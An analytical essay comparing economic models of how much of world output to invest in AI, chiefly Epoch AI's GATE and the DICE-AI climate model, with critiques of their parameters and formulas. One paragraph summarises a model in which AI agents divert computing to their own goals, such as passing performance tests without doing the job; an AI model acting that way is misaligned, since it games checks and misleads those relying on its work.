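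Some of these conflicts look like mistakes. The paper's calculation of software research spending comes to $5 billion, but the heading above it gives $10 billion. The 0.0625 is probably the lower end of the allowed range, swapped with the default. The conflict over λ/φ is the most serious because it greatly changes the pace of research.

### Covering eleven factors of ten

GATE starts from a run of 5 × 10^25 operations, Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra. Full automation takes 63 billion times as much, or 10.8 orders of magnitude more. Running longer can supply 2.5 of these orders of magnitude. Hardware efficiency can supply up to 5 and software efficiency up to 4, although neither fully reaches its limit. The rest has to come from spending more on training.

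The next table shows how much spending is still needed after different amounts of progress. The last column gives the list price of the chips that could finish the necessary training in one year at full speed. By the same measure, the starting run needs $50 million of chips.

| Case | From hardware | From software | From longer running | Left for spending | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
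| No progress in hardware or software | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 8.3 | $10,000 trillion |
| Both halfway to their limits, no longer running | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 6.3 | $100 trillion |
| Both halfway to their limits | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.8 | $0.3 trillion |

Without research, the chips would cost about 90 years of world output. With hardware and software efficiency both halfway to their limits, they would cost about a third of what the nine big cloud companies are expected to invest in 2026. But if hardware research stays at $100 billion a year, hardware efficiency would take more than 30 years to get halfway, and a tenfold budget would shorten that by only 28 percent. Over the next decade or so, most of the progress would have to come from better software, running the chips for longer and spending more.

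Spending has also been the main source of growth in training compute so far. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Improvements in chip performance per dollar, which has risen 49 percent a year since 2023, account for the rest. Part of the extra spending went to longer training runs, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. GATE leaves out this possibility because it models training as a single endless run.

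The model also leaves out the time it takes to move data between chips. *GATE* cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who found that this delay could severely limit training beyond 10^28 to 10^31 operations. Even in the most favorable case in the table, training takes 10^32 actual operations. A shortage of training data, which the model also ignores, could limit training sooner.

### How much computing full automation takes

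Epoch AI took the figure of 10^36.5 from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, known as *Bio Anchors*. Cotra made several guesses at the computing needed for advanced AI by comparing it with biological processes, and took a weighted average. One started from the computing that a human brain does, and another counted all the computing in animal brains over the course of evolution.

Cotra's model put the arrival of advanced AI around the 2050s, which now looks about 20 years too late. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces most of the error to software. Relying mainly on one paper about image recognition, Cotra assumed algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but they improved about threefold a year. Effective compute for training therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. According to Alexander, putting the newer rates into a 2023 update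 of Cotra's model moves its date from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander defends the computing requirement itself, arguing that the highest and lowest guesses roughly cancel out and that using only the human brain comparison, for tasks lasting hours to days, gives nearly the same answer. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating the requirement is the hard part, and notes that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who praised Cotra's model, threw out the biological comparisons and used his own estimates. The objection is strong because data since 2020 on how fast computing and algorithms have improved can't show how much computing full automation will take.

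Another problem with using Cotra's figure in GATE is that it estimates the requirement for "transformative AI" rather than full automation. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for general readers, focuses on AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Those activities don't include every task in the economy, so the requirement for full automation could be higher.

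The other problem has the opposite effect and is easier to measure. Cotra's figure assumes 2020 algorithms, but GATE counts effective compute in operations with 2025 algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the requirement would fall by a factor of 243 over those five years, to about 10^34.1. Even at GATE's own rate of 70 percent a year, it would fall by a factor of 14. Epoch AI doesn't mention any such correction.

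The AI of 2026 provides a rough check on the model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run with a public estimate, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, ten times GATE's starting run. Developers rarely disclose the size of newer runs. If training compute has kept growing fivefold a year since the start of 2025 and algorithms have kept improving threefold a year, the largest run at the end of 2026 is equivalent to about 10^28 operations with 2025 algorithms. The bonus for longer running raises that to 10^30.6.

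This is almost exactly the threshold, so GATE's automation function implies that the best AI of late 2026 can do only 10 percent of tasks, no more than at the start of 2025. That is hard to believe, because in early 2026 Alexander already described AI systems as working through tasks that take people hours and close to managing day-long ones. Lowering the requirement to 10^34.1 and moving the threshold to match raises the figure to 31 percent.

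A much lower requirement would have the opposite problem, because current systems still can't replace whole employees. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

Other starting values are also out of date. GATE initially has hardware improving by 27.5 percent a year and software by 70 percent, while recent rates are 49 percent and about 200 percent. Its $5 billion starting budget for software research pays for 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each, but no computing for experiments. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though some of that went to serving customers. Making the starting budget ten times as large, with the same initial rate of progress, reduces the progress from any given amount of research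 spending by only 28 percent.

The training requirement matters far more, and the Epoch AI documentation lists it among the model's most important inputs. Users can set it anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41. At 10^33, growth at recent rates would make full automation possible by early 2029. At 10^41, spending on training would have to rise more than 6,000-fold even if hardware, software and the length of training runs all reached their limits.

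## How GATE chooses the investment share, and what it finds

The last part of GATE is close to a textbook growth model. Human and digital workers produce output, and a planner decides each year how much of it to consume and how much to invest.

### From tasks to output

World output in a year is

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ.

T is the labor input, which combines people and digital workers. K is ordinary capital, and F is things nobody can make more of, such as land. By default, α is 0.35 and μ is 0, so F has no effect and the exponent on labor is 0.65. A is constant, so GATE has no technological progress outside AI. The simulation starts with $450 trillion of ordinary capital and 3.6 billion workers, whose number grows by 0.25 percent a year.

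The labor input adds up work on a continuous range of tasks, numbered from 0 (easiest for AI) to 1 (hardest):

T = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.65.

Tᵢ is the number of people assigned to task i, plus the number of digital workers assigned to it if AI can do the task. Because the substitution parameter ρ is below zero, a huge amount of work on one task can't make up for too little on another. Epoch AI took the value of ρ from studies of how easily capital replaces labor in whole economies, not how easily one task replaces another.

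Suppose AI can do a share f of all tasks and digital workers are so plentiful that those tasks no longer hold anything back. By default, displaced people move at once to the remaining tasks, and the labor input becomes

T = L × (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1) = L × (1 − f)^(−2.54),

where L is the number of people working. If people can't move, the exponent is only −1.54. The table shows the resulting labor input as a multiple of what people would supply without any automation.

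| Share of tasks AI can do | Displaced people move to other tasks | Displaced people don't move |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 21 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 350 | 35 |

Output rises by less than this until ordinary capital catches up. At 30 percent, for example, a labor input of 2.5 raises output 1.8-fold if capital stays the same.

At full automation no task depends on people, so the labor input can grow as fast as computing does. But to give every task as many digital workers as it has people now, the world would need about 1.7 × 10^32 effective operations a year, 17,000 times the starting capacity, even with the lowest computing requirement per worker. The chips would cost $170 trillion at starting prices and with starting software, or $1.7 trillion if chips and algorithms both became ten times as efficient.

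### What the planner maximizes

The planner divides each year's output among five uses:

Y = L × c + I_K + I_Q + I_H + I_S.

These are consumption (c per person), ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research. The AI investment share is the sum of the last three divided by Y.

The goal is to make lifetime welfare as large as possible:

∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt.

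The time discount rate β is 5 percent, the curvature of utility η is 1.45, and g is population growth, which slightly offsets the discounting because later years have more people.

With these values, a dollar invested now that pays off in ten years has to return $1.65 if people are no richer by then, $4.50 if their consumption has doubled, and $46 if it has risen tenfold. The lack of other technological progress in GATE lowers the required return somewhat, because people would hardly get richer without AI. GATE's planner invests heavily in AI despite the high required return, a result that a later section examines.

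Epoch AI's software searches for the best plan because no formula gives it. According to the technical paper, *GATE*, the program starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that raises welfare. The plan has five free choices a year (four to divide output and one to divide computing) over 160 years, so the program adjusts 800 numbers. It reports only the first 80 years.

### Moving a dollar into AI

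On the best path, the last dollar put to each use adds the same amount to lifetime welfare. If it added more in software research than in consumption, the planner would move money from consumption to software research until the two were equal.

Ordinary capital looks like a poor investment at the start. The last dollar of it adds 0.35 × 110/450 dollars, or 8.6 cents, to yearly output, and 6.5 cents of that dollar wears out each year. The net return is about 2 percent, but the planner requires at least 5 percent whenever consumption isn't falling. The planner would therefore cut ordinary investment even if AI didn't exist.

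Keeping the stock of ordinary capital constant costs about $30 trillion a year, or 27 percent of world output. That is more than GATE's planner spends on AI in 2025, so the planner could fund all of the AI investment by letting buildings and machinery wear out, without cutting consumption. Output would drop by only about 2 percent in the first year. Epoch AI's March 2025 announcement of *GATE* describes a large shift of resources from ordinary capital to chip factories and data centers. Part of the headline share is therefore due to the low return on everything else under GATE's default settings.

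The planner can rebuild ordinary capital later, when it is worth more. If digital workers doubled the labor input, the last dollar of capital would add 13 cents to yearly output instead of 8.6 cents.

An extra dollar of AI spending, by contrast, earns almost nothing at first. In GATE, AI can do the easiest 10 percent of tasks from the start, and these take so little computing that there can already be thousands of digital workers for every person doing them. Doubling the world's AI hardware would therefore raise output by only about 0.01 percent, or $13 billion a year, by the model's formulas.

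The payoff comes from training AI to do more tasks. Suppose the planner moves $1 trillion from consumption to software research in the first year:

1. The research budget rises from $5 billion to about $1 trillion. Because returns diminish steeply, this only doubles the pace of progress, from 70 to 147 percent a year.
2. After a year, algorithms are 2.5 times as efficient as at the start instead of 1.7 times. Each operation used for training now counts for 45 percent more.
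3. Once AI is past the threshold at which training starts to pay off, 45 percent more training lets it do another 2.5 percent of all tasks.
4. If AI could otherwise do 30 percent of tasks, and there is enough computing to run it, output is about 6 percent higher, or more than $6 trillion a year.

A second trillion dollars speeds up research much less and adds only about 1 percent to output, but that is still more than $1 trillion a year for a single payment of $1 trillion. The gain shrinks over time because ideas get harder to find and full automation would have arrived eventually anyway. Even so, returns of this size help explain why the planner spends trillions.

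### Why spending jumps at once

GATE makes it expensive to expand the stock of hardware quickly, but it has no cost for changing the budget. The planner knows how automation will unfold, doesn't have to raise money and isn't bound by what the world spent in 2024. Investment is therefore on the best path from the first simulated year, however far that is from actual spending. Epoch AI gives this as the reason the early results don't match current data.

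The planner also has reasons not to wait. Spending ten years' research budget in one year would buy much less progress than spreading it over ten, so a planner who wants better algorithms in 2035 starts paying for them in 2025. Adjustment costs have a similar effect on hardware purchases.

The benefits also start soon in the model, because the planner can redirect existing computing capacity. GATE's starting training run used only 0.5 percent of a year's capacity. Since extra compute for running AI adds so little output at first, the planner could use nine-tenths of all capacity for training and lose only about 0.1 percent of output. With software improving at its initial rate, AI would reach the threshold in about a year, even if the hardware stock didn't grow. By the previous section's estimate, the real world won't reach it until the end of 2026.

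GATE's documentation puts initial hardware spending at $200 billion a year, which is hard to reconcile with the starting capacity of 10^28 operations a year, worth just $10 billion at the model's starting prices. Epoch AI started from two estimates of the world's total capacity, 10^29 and 3 × 10^29, and cut them to 10^28 on the grounds that not all of it could go to training.

Adjustment costs depend on the size of the stock, so such a small starting stock makes them enormous. Under the published formula, spending 10 percent of output, or $11 trillion, on hardware in the first year would buy chips with a list price of $43 billion. The last chip would cost about 900 times its list price. With a starting stock of 3 × 10^29, the same money would buy $470 billion of chips, 11 times as many. It's hard to say whether this correction would raise or lower the best share, because each dollar would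 buy more but the planner would need fewer dollars. Either way, a doubtful starting value may account for much of the first year's cost.

### The default results

In the March 2025 announcement, Epoch AI reported that the model immediately puts about 20 percent of world output into AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Investment in computing alone might exceed 10 percent of output, about 50 times the level at the time. During automation, the economy would grow 6 to 60 percent a year, or 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3 percent.

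By June 2025 the figure was higher. Potlogea and Ho, also using default settings, put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. They don't explain the increase. Their figure is about 50 times what the nine largest cloud companies invested that year.

They also found that growth could exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Explosive growth, above 30 percent a year, required AI to do 50 to 70 percent of them. These results surprised them because they had expected the tasks AI can't do to hold the economy back for longer.

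The production function shows where these numbers come from. If ordinary capital stays fixed and digital workers are plentiful, the growth rate of output is

0.65 × 2.54 × (yearly increase in f) / (1 − f).

When the share of tasks AI can do, f, is 30 percent, growth of 20 percent a year requires f to rise by 8.5 percentage points a year. At the same pace of automation, growth reaches 30 percent a year when f is about 53 percent, because each additional point adds more to growth when fewer tasks are left. This fits Potlogea and Ho's range.

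An increase of 8.5 points a year requires effective training compute to grow only 3.6-fold a year, far less than the roughly 15-fold that recent trends imply. GATE's rapid growth therefore depends on the assumptions that more training makes AI able to do a wide range of work and that the economy uses each new ability immediately, rather than on unusually fast AI development.

In GATE with its default settings, world output grows by 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call the model's early growth far too aggressive to be plausible and consider the 2027 figure extremely unlikely to be right. Ordinary growth in 2027 won't strictly refute the model, because the 23 percent depends on simulated investments in 2025 that didn't happen in reality. A fairer test would feed actual spending into the equations and compare the results with actual growth.

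But rejecting the growth forecast also weakens the case for the investment. The planner spends $25 trillion in 2025 because, in the model, that spending brings rapid growth within a few years. If the growth came much later or were much slower, the best share for 2025 would probably be lower.

### Three optional additions

Epoch AI built three additions that make the results less extreme. All of them are switched off by default.

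**Research wedge.** Because companies receive only part of the benefits of their research, the research wedge, ξ, makes the planner undervalue research by dividing research spending by ξ when judging its effect. The default is 8. The paper gives the perceived effect of another dollar on the growth rate of hardware efficiency as

θ × λ × H^(−φ) × (R/ξ)^(λ−1),

where R is research spending, and uses the same form for software. As printed, this formula does the opposite of what Epoch AI intends. Because λ − 1 is negative, a larger ξ makes research look more valuable. The correct derivative has another factor of 1/ξ.

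With that factor included, the value of another dollar of research is multiplied by ξ^(−λ). Since λ is 0.14, a wedge of 10 lowers that value by 28 percent. If nothing else changed, the planner would cut research spending by about 31 percent, whereas companies that received only a tenth of the value of their research would cut it by 93 percent. The wedge also doesn't apply to hardware purchases. Potlogea and Ho's finding that a wedge of 10 barely changes investment in 2025 is therefore unsurprising, and it is little evidence of how much private companies would underinvest.

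Epoch AI's paper and documentation describe the wedge differently. In the paper, the planner commits to a plan based on the undervalued returns, and the simulation then applies the true returns, so technology progresses faster than the planner expected. In the documentation, the wedge also lowers the true benefits of research, and Epoch AI calls it "quite conservative" for that reason.

**Investor uncertainty.** By default the planner knows that AI will eventually be able to do every task. This addition replaces that certainty with several possible limits. All the possibilities follow the same automation function at first, but each one levels off at a different share of tasks. The planner gives each a probability Gᵢ and maximizes average welfare:

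Σ Gᵢ × U(x, fᵢ),

where x is the plan and U(x, fᵢ) is lifetime welfare if possibility i is true.

When AI passes one of the possible limits on automation, the planner rules out that limit and raises the probabilities of the others. For example, the planner might start with a 50 percent chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, a 30 percent chance that it stops at 80 percent, and a 20 percent chance that it never stops. Once AI can do more than half of tasks, the paper's formula scales up the remaining probabilities in proportion, to 60 and 40 percent. The documentation uses the same example but splits the lost 50 percent evenly, giving 55 and 45 percent. Proportional scaling is standard, and the difference is small.

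Uncertainty about the limit can delay investment, but in every simulation the highest limit turns out to be the true one.

Potlogea and Ho modeled a planner who thinks automation is equally likely to stop at 30 percent of tasks or to reach all of them. Together with a wedge of 10, this lowered the AI investment share in 2025 from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent, or roughly $16 trillion. The drop might have been larger if the bad outcome were worse. Going from 10 to 30 percent of tasks nearly doubles the labor input when displaced people can move to other tasks, so even the pessimistic outcome brings a very large gain. An investor who feared that AI would add only a few percent to output would have much more reason to invest less.

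**No movement of displaced workers.** The third addition fixes the number of people in each task, apart from population growth:

Lᵢ(t) = Lᵢ(0) × e^(gt).

A translator whose work AI takes over can then never become a nurse. The tasks that AI has not taken over limit output more than they do under the default, as the last column of the earlier table shows. Epoch AI considers this assumption extremely pessimistic and the default too optimistic, since most people can change jobs but need time and training. The model has no setting between the two.

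The next table brings together the results that Potlogea and Ho report for different settings.

| Settings | AI share of world output in 2025 | Growth of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 24% | Over 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks |
| Research wedge of 10 | Barely changed | – |
| Wedge of 10 and uncertainty | About 15% | – |
| All three additions | – | 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks |

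Growth still becomes explosive around full automation with all three additions, which Potlogea and Ho take as a sign that the finding is robust. It is robust to these changes, but none of them prevents full automation, and at that point an economy can produce its own labor in any version of the model. The additions also leave out delays in adoption, the cost of robots and the possibility that training compute improves ability less than GATE assumes.

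### How Epoch AI explains the gap

Even 15 percent of world output is about 20 times the share that the largest cloud companies are investing in 2026. Potlogea and Ho consider several explanations for the gap but say they can't identify the main one.

Some concern the returns investors can expect to keep. Companies may capture only a small part of AI's benefits, future regulations may slow its adoption, and governments may heavily tax unusually large profits. Others concern how people make decisions. Investors may avoid bets whose odds they can't estimate, assume that the future will resemble the past, or follow everyone else. The cost of automating physical work is also uncertain.

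The last possibility is that GATE is wrong in important ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho accept this but still conclude that the results should move people at least somewhat toward thinking the world invests too little in AI.

That conclusion is reasonable if it calls for only a small change of opinion. A gap this large is evidence against the model as well as against investors' judgment, and the calculations above give three reasons to doubt the 24 percent figure: the model assumes a low return on ordinary capital, starts with an implausibly small stock of hardware, and has the economy adopt AI without delay. Even so, current revenue is a poor guide to how much to invest, because the spending comes before the benefits.

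Potlogea and Ho also defend the model by noting that critics attack it from both sides. Skeptics object that it leaves out robots, slow adoption and market power, while some AI researchers object that it leaves out AI's effect on technology in general and AI systems that rapidly improve their own software. But opposite errors don't necessarily cancel, and they can affect the investment share differently from growth. For instance, if AI could soon improve its own software without much money, growth would be faster but the best level of spending might be lower.

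### What the numbers are for, and what has changed since

Epoch AI has always warned against taking GATE's numbers literally. According to the documentation, they show what would follow from a set of assumptions and aren't Epoch AI's forecasts, and the general patterns are more reliable than the quantities. Epoch AI also expects the model to do poorly near and after full automation. In the simulations, for example, training stops once AI can do every task, although it might be worth training AI to do things that people can't.

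The search for the best plan can also go wrong, because a program that improves a guess step by step may stop at a plan that beats all similar plans but isn't the best one. To catch this, Epoch AI compares each result with a much simpler plan, which should never do better, and with a plan found using a slightly different measure of welfare. In an earlier version of its documentation, Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and see whether it changes a lot. The technical paper's appendix still contains a drafting note suggesting that someone explain how the program avoids getting stuck.

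In its March 2025 announcement, Epoch AI said it would soon publish a second technical paper examining GATE's predictions in more detail, but it doesn't appear to have done so. Potlogea and Ho's June 2025 newsletter article covers some of the same material but reports only a few settings. In late November 2026, the documentation still listed an analysis of which assumptions matter most as a future plan, and its equations and defaults were essentially the same as in 2025. None of the ten newest items on Epoch AI's economics page, which date from May to October 2026, is about GATE.

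Epoch AI hasn't withdrawn its main conclusion either. Its *2025 impact report* (2026) says that GATE shows how explosive growth could come about, with over a fifth of yearly output reinvested in AI even when it is uncertain how much AI can automate. This is more than the 15 percent that Potlogea and Ho found for 2025 with uncertainty included. Both figures could be right if the share rises in later years or if the report assumed less uncertainty. The report also lists fitting the model to real data and producing realistic predictions as remaining work.

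Some of Epoch AI's later work questions parts of the argument. Its article on lead times calls the $25 trillion figure dubious. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that models of technological progress have neglected how well people or AI systems can divide up research and combine the results. For example, two teams that make the same discovery contribute little more than one team would. GATE partly accounts for this, since doubling a research budget in the model speeds up progress by only 10 percent, but it applies that figure to budgets hundreds of times larger than any the world has tried.

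## A climate-economy model that gives shares between 3 and 13 percent

DICE-AI, which Huiying Ye, Richard Tol and Fangzhi Wang present in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, gives smaller shares than GATE's 24 percent. It starts from assumptions about growth, while GATE starts from assumptions about what computers will be able to do. DICE-AI adds an AI sector to DICE, a model economists have used since the 1990s to weigh the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions against the damage from warming. In the model, a planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary investment, AI investment and emission cuts. The best share for AI investment in 2100 ranges from 3.3 to 12.7 percent, depending on how much AI speeds up growth and how strict climate policy is.

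### Two ways AI raises output

World output in DICE-AI is

Y = A × K^γ × L^(1−γ),

where A is productivity, K is ordinary capital, L is labor and γ is capital's share of income, initially 0.3. AI acts only by changing A and γ. How much it changes them depends on the output of the AI sector, y, which has its own capital and workers. The sector always employs 0.3 percent of the labor force, so investment can add machines to it but not people. Doubling its capital raises y by only 27 percent, and doubling y takes almost eight times as much capital.

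The first channel is faster productivity growth. A grows at a rate of

g + θ × (y − y₀) × A^(−b),

where g is the growth that DICE already forecasts and y₀ is what the AI sector would produce if the world kept investing 0.31 percent of its output in AI, the estimated rate for 2020. The exponent b makes new ideas harder to find as productivity rises. With b at 3.1, a value from studies of the US economy, the same extra AI output adds only about a ninth as much to growth once productivity has doubled. If AI worked only through this channel, the best investment share would therefore fall over time.

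The second channel is automation, which raises γ toward a ceiling of 0.34 or 0.40, depending on the case. On its own, this channel makes the best share rise over time. Ye, Tol and Wang explain that the full effect of automation takes decades to appear. Another reason is that automation is worth more when each person has more capital, because in the production function, raising γ by one percentage point raises output by about ln(K/L) percent. Capital per person starts at about $38,000, or 38 in DICE's units, so the gain is 3.6 percent. With four times as much capital per person, it is 5 percent. With both channels, the best share first falls and then rises.

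The formula for the second channel, which makes the share rise, is flawed because the channel's strength depends partly on an arbitrary choice of units. If DICE counted capital per person in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, the same one-point increase in γ would raise output by more than 10 percent, even though the economy would be the same.

### The best share in the two cases

Ye, Tol and Wang choose the remaining parameters to match two historical precedents. In the cautious case, AI resembles earlier information technology and raises productivity by a total of 0.265 percent over the decade to 2030, half of Acemoglu's central estimate. Growth in output per person settles at about 2.1 percent a year from mid-century, whereas in DICE without AI it declines to 1.8 percent by 2100. Output per person is 4 percent higher than without AI by mid-century and 14 percent higher by 2100.

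In the other case, AI resembles an industrial revolution. The paper estimates that growth sped up 2.5-fold in England during the age of steam, 2.24-fold worldwide in the late nineteenth century and 2.08-fold with the digital technologies that spread after 1970. It therefore assumes that AI raises growth per person in 2100 about 2.3-fold, from 1.8 to 4.1 percent a year.

| Climate assumption | AI like earlier information technology, 2050 | AI like earlier information technology, 2100 | AI like an industrial revolution, 2100 |
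|---|---|---|---|
| No climate damage | 2.1% | 3.7% | – |
| Weak climate policy | 2.0% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| Best carbon tax | – | 3.6% | – |
| Warming limited to 2°C | – | 3.7% | 12.7% |

All of these are shares of world output. The paper's text gives 2050 as the year for the 3.6 percent share under the best carbon tax, but this must be a mistake for 2100, because the best share in 2050 is only 2.1 percent even without climate damage.

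The figures for 2100 are a poor guide to what the model implies today. The paper shows most of the near-term shares in charts, but it also tabulates spending on emission cuts and the ratio of that spending to AI investment. Dividing the spending by the ratio gives AI investment of about $4 trillion in 2030 in the cautious case, a little over 2 percent of world output. In the industrial revolution case, it gives $14 to $30 trillion in 2025, or 9 to 19 percent of world output. The range is wide because the published ratio is rounded to 0.002. For 2050, the same method gives about $54 trillion, between a tenth and a fifth of world output.

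In the industrial revolution case, the planner therefore invests about as much in AI in 2025 as the $25 trillion that Potlogea and Ho report for GATE, although growth stays far below the explosive range. The planner funds this investment in a similar way, by diverting so much money from ordinary capital in the early years that the stock of buildings and machinery shrinks.

Even the cautious case implies spending about four times what the nine largest cloud companies are expected to invest in 2026. The planner is patient enough to spend 2 percent of output every year for only a 4 percent gain by mid-century. The time discount rate is 1.1 percent and the curvature of utility, η, is 1.35, which are the averages that economists recommended in a survey. With these values, the Ramsey rule requires investments to return 3.9 percent a year when consumption per person grows by 2.1 percent a year.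 With GATE's values, they would have to return 8 percent.

Under these assumptions, AI is worth as much to the planner as a permanent 7 percent increase in consumption in the cautious case and an 86 percent increase in the industrial revolution case, before counting its effects on the climate. With the much lower discounting of the *Stern Review*, a British government report on climate change, the value in the cautious case rises from 7 to 47 percent.

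### Why climate damage lowers the return on AI

DICE subtracts climate damage from output. The loss rises with the square of warming, from 3.1 percent of output at 3°C to 7 percent at 4.5°C, so damage also reduces the output that AI adds. AI investment causes some of the warming, because data centers use a lot of energy and a larger economy emits more. Under weak climate policy, with a carbon price that starts at $6 per tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5 percent a year, AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 in the cautious case and 0.8°C in the industrial revolution case, where total warming reaches 4.2°C.

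In the industrial revolution case, the best share is 5.1 percent under weak policy and 12.7 percent under a 2°C limit. The AI sector's emissions explain more of this gap than the loss of about 6 percent of output, which is too small to explain it alone. By 2100 the economy is so large, and the planet already so warm, that each additional tonne of carbon dioxide does about $4,200 of damage. The AI sector adds about 40 billion tonnes that year, causing around $170 trillion of damage, which is roughly as much as the planner invests in AI that year.

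Under weak policy, the world's effort to cut emissions is fixed, so the planner can limit warming only by investing less in AI. Under a strict 2°C limit, the industrial revolution case has no net emissions by 2100, and the cuts cost about $93 trillion that year, or some 3 percent of output. Additional AI capital then causes hardly any warming, so the planner can invest as much in AI as the economic return justifies. In the same case, climate costs cancel about a quarter of AI's gains under weak policy but only about 1 percent under the best carbon tax.

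AI also reduces climate damage, for instance through better flood warnings. In the model, unlimited AI capital would prevent 42 percent of the damage, and the planner counts the prevented damage as part of the return.

Companies would not respond to weak climate policy as the planner does, because a company that pays a few dollars per tonne of carbon has little reason to consider thousands of dollars of damage to everyone else. The share that would be best for the world drops from 12.7 to 5.1 percent if the world fails to control emissions, but actual investment would not necessarily fall.

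### DICE-AI and GATE side by side

The table compares DICE-AI with the default version of GATE, using the settings in the technical paper *GATE*.

| Feature | GATE | DICE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the simulation | 2025 | 2020, in five-year steps |
| Year of the headline shares | 2025 | 2100 |
| World output at the start | About $110 trillion at market exchange rates | $135 trillion at purchasing power parity |
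| What AI does | Takes over tasks from people | Raises productivity growth and capital's share of income |
| Full automation | Possible by design | Impossible, since capital's share can't exceed 34 or 40 percent |
| Growth | Follows from the technology, reaching 23% in 2027 | Set by calibration, at 2.1% or 4.1% per person in 2100 |
| Technological progress outside AI | None | Taken from DICE |
| Time discount rate and η | 5% and 1.45 | 1.1% and 1.35 |
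| AI capital lost each year | 30% of computing hardware | 10% |
| Extra cost of expanding quickly | Steep for computing hardware | None |
| Climate damage | None | Reduces output |

A rule of thumb helps to separate the differences that matter from those that don't. In an economy that grows steadily, the best AI investment share is

E × (g + δ) / (r + δ),

where E is the percentage by which output rises when AI capital rises by 1 percent, g is the growth rate of output, δ is the share of AI capital lost each year and r is the required return. The planner adds AI capital until the last dollar earns r + δ, and then has to replace what wears out and keep up with growth.

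In the cautious case, a share of 3.7 percent in 2100 implies that E is about 0.042. Raising δ from 10 to 30 percent, as in GATE, would increase the share only to about 4 percent. Using GATE's discounting while keeping δ at 10 percent would lower the share to about 2.8 percent. The true effect of discounting is probably larger, because the rule ignores the delay between investing in AI and getting the full productivity gain. So the difference in depreciation explains little of the difference between the two models' shares, and the difference in discounting should make DICE-AI's shares higher than GATE's.

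The remaining factor is E, which is much larger in GATE than in DICE-AI. In GATE, if there is enough computing to run the AI, 1 percent more effective training compute raises output by about 0.16 percent when AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and by 0.36 percent when it can do 70 percent. E stays small in DICE-AI under the assumptions that the AI sector can't hire a larger share of workers, ideas get harder to find, and people always remain essential to production. Even with γ at its highest value of 0.40, doubling ordinary capital raises output by only 32 percent, compared with 23 percent at the start.

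For the industrial revolution case, much of the apparent gap between DICE-AI and GATE comes from comparing different years and different measures of output. GATE's $25 trillion would be about 16 percent of DICE-AI's world output in 2025, within the 9 to 19 percent estimated above. But the models reach similar shares for different reasons. DICE-AI has a patient planner who can expand AI capital at no extra cost, while GATE has an impatient one who faces steep costs but expects a much larger gain.

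Ye, Tol and Wang chose the growth rates before solving for investment, so DICE-AI can't show which of its two cases is more likely, or whether both are too modest. The model's starting investment rate, for 2020, is also uncertain. It comes from Stanford University's record of financing deals for private AI companies, multiplied by 1.9 to allow for listed companies and governments. Money raised in such deals isn't necessarily spent on computers or research in the same year.

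### Other models that solve for AI investment

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, compares the AI capacity that private owners install with what a planner would choose. In this model, AI agents divert some computing from useful work to their own goals, such as passing a performance test without doing the job. The more they divert, the greater the risk of an event that destroys part of everyone's output. With one sector and certain conditions on the risk, a planner would install slightly less capacity than the market does. In an example with two sectors, expanding AI in one makes useful work in the other more profitable, and the planner would install more than the market does. The results show whether the market installs too much or too little, but they don't give a percentage of world output.

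*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) considers whose saving pays for automation. At first, some of the money may have to come from workers' wages. The paper looks for the point at which saving from the income of capital and artificial labor is enough to maintain automation and extend it to new tasks. It also examines how fast to invest and how quickly to stop relying on workers' saving. Neither GATE nor DICE-AI has this financing constraint.

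Models that include the possibility of catastrophe can give a share near zero. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner with realistic risk aversion would avoid developing transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones instead calculates the share of GDP to spend on making AI safer, and finds that at least 1 percent a year is justified in most cases.

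## Whether automation would raise output as much as the models assume

Output responds much more strongly to AI in GATE than in DICE-AI. Critics disagree about whether GATE's response is too strong or too weak. If AI can never do some kinds of work, the total gain is smaller and the best share of output to invest is permanently lower. If the gain only comes later, the best share is lower now but may rise later. And if money can't speed up whatever is limiting AI, an extra dollar of investment earns little, however large the eventual gain.

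### How the remaining tasks hold output back

A hospital with unlimited AI diagnosis but no more nurses than before can treat only a few more patients. GATE captures this by setting the substitution parameter, ρ, below zero in its formula for the labor input:

T = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ).

Suppose that L people work in equal numbers on all tasks, so that T = L. AI then provides unlimited labor for a share f of the tasks:

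1. On the automated tasks, the amount of work, Tᵢ, is infinite. Infinity raised to a negative power is zero, so these tasks drop out of the sum and no longer limit anything.
2. The people who did them move to the other tasks, each of which now has L/(1 − f) people instead of L.
3. The sum is therefore (1 − f) × (L/(1 − f))^ρ.
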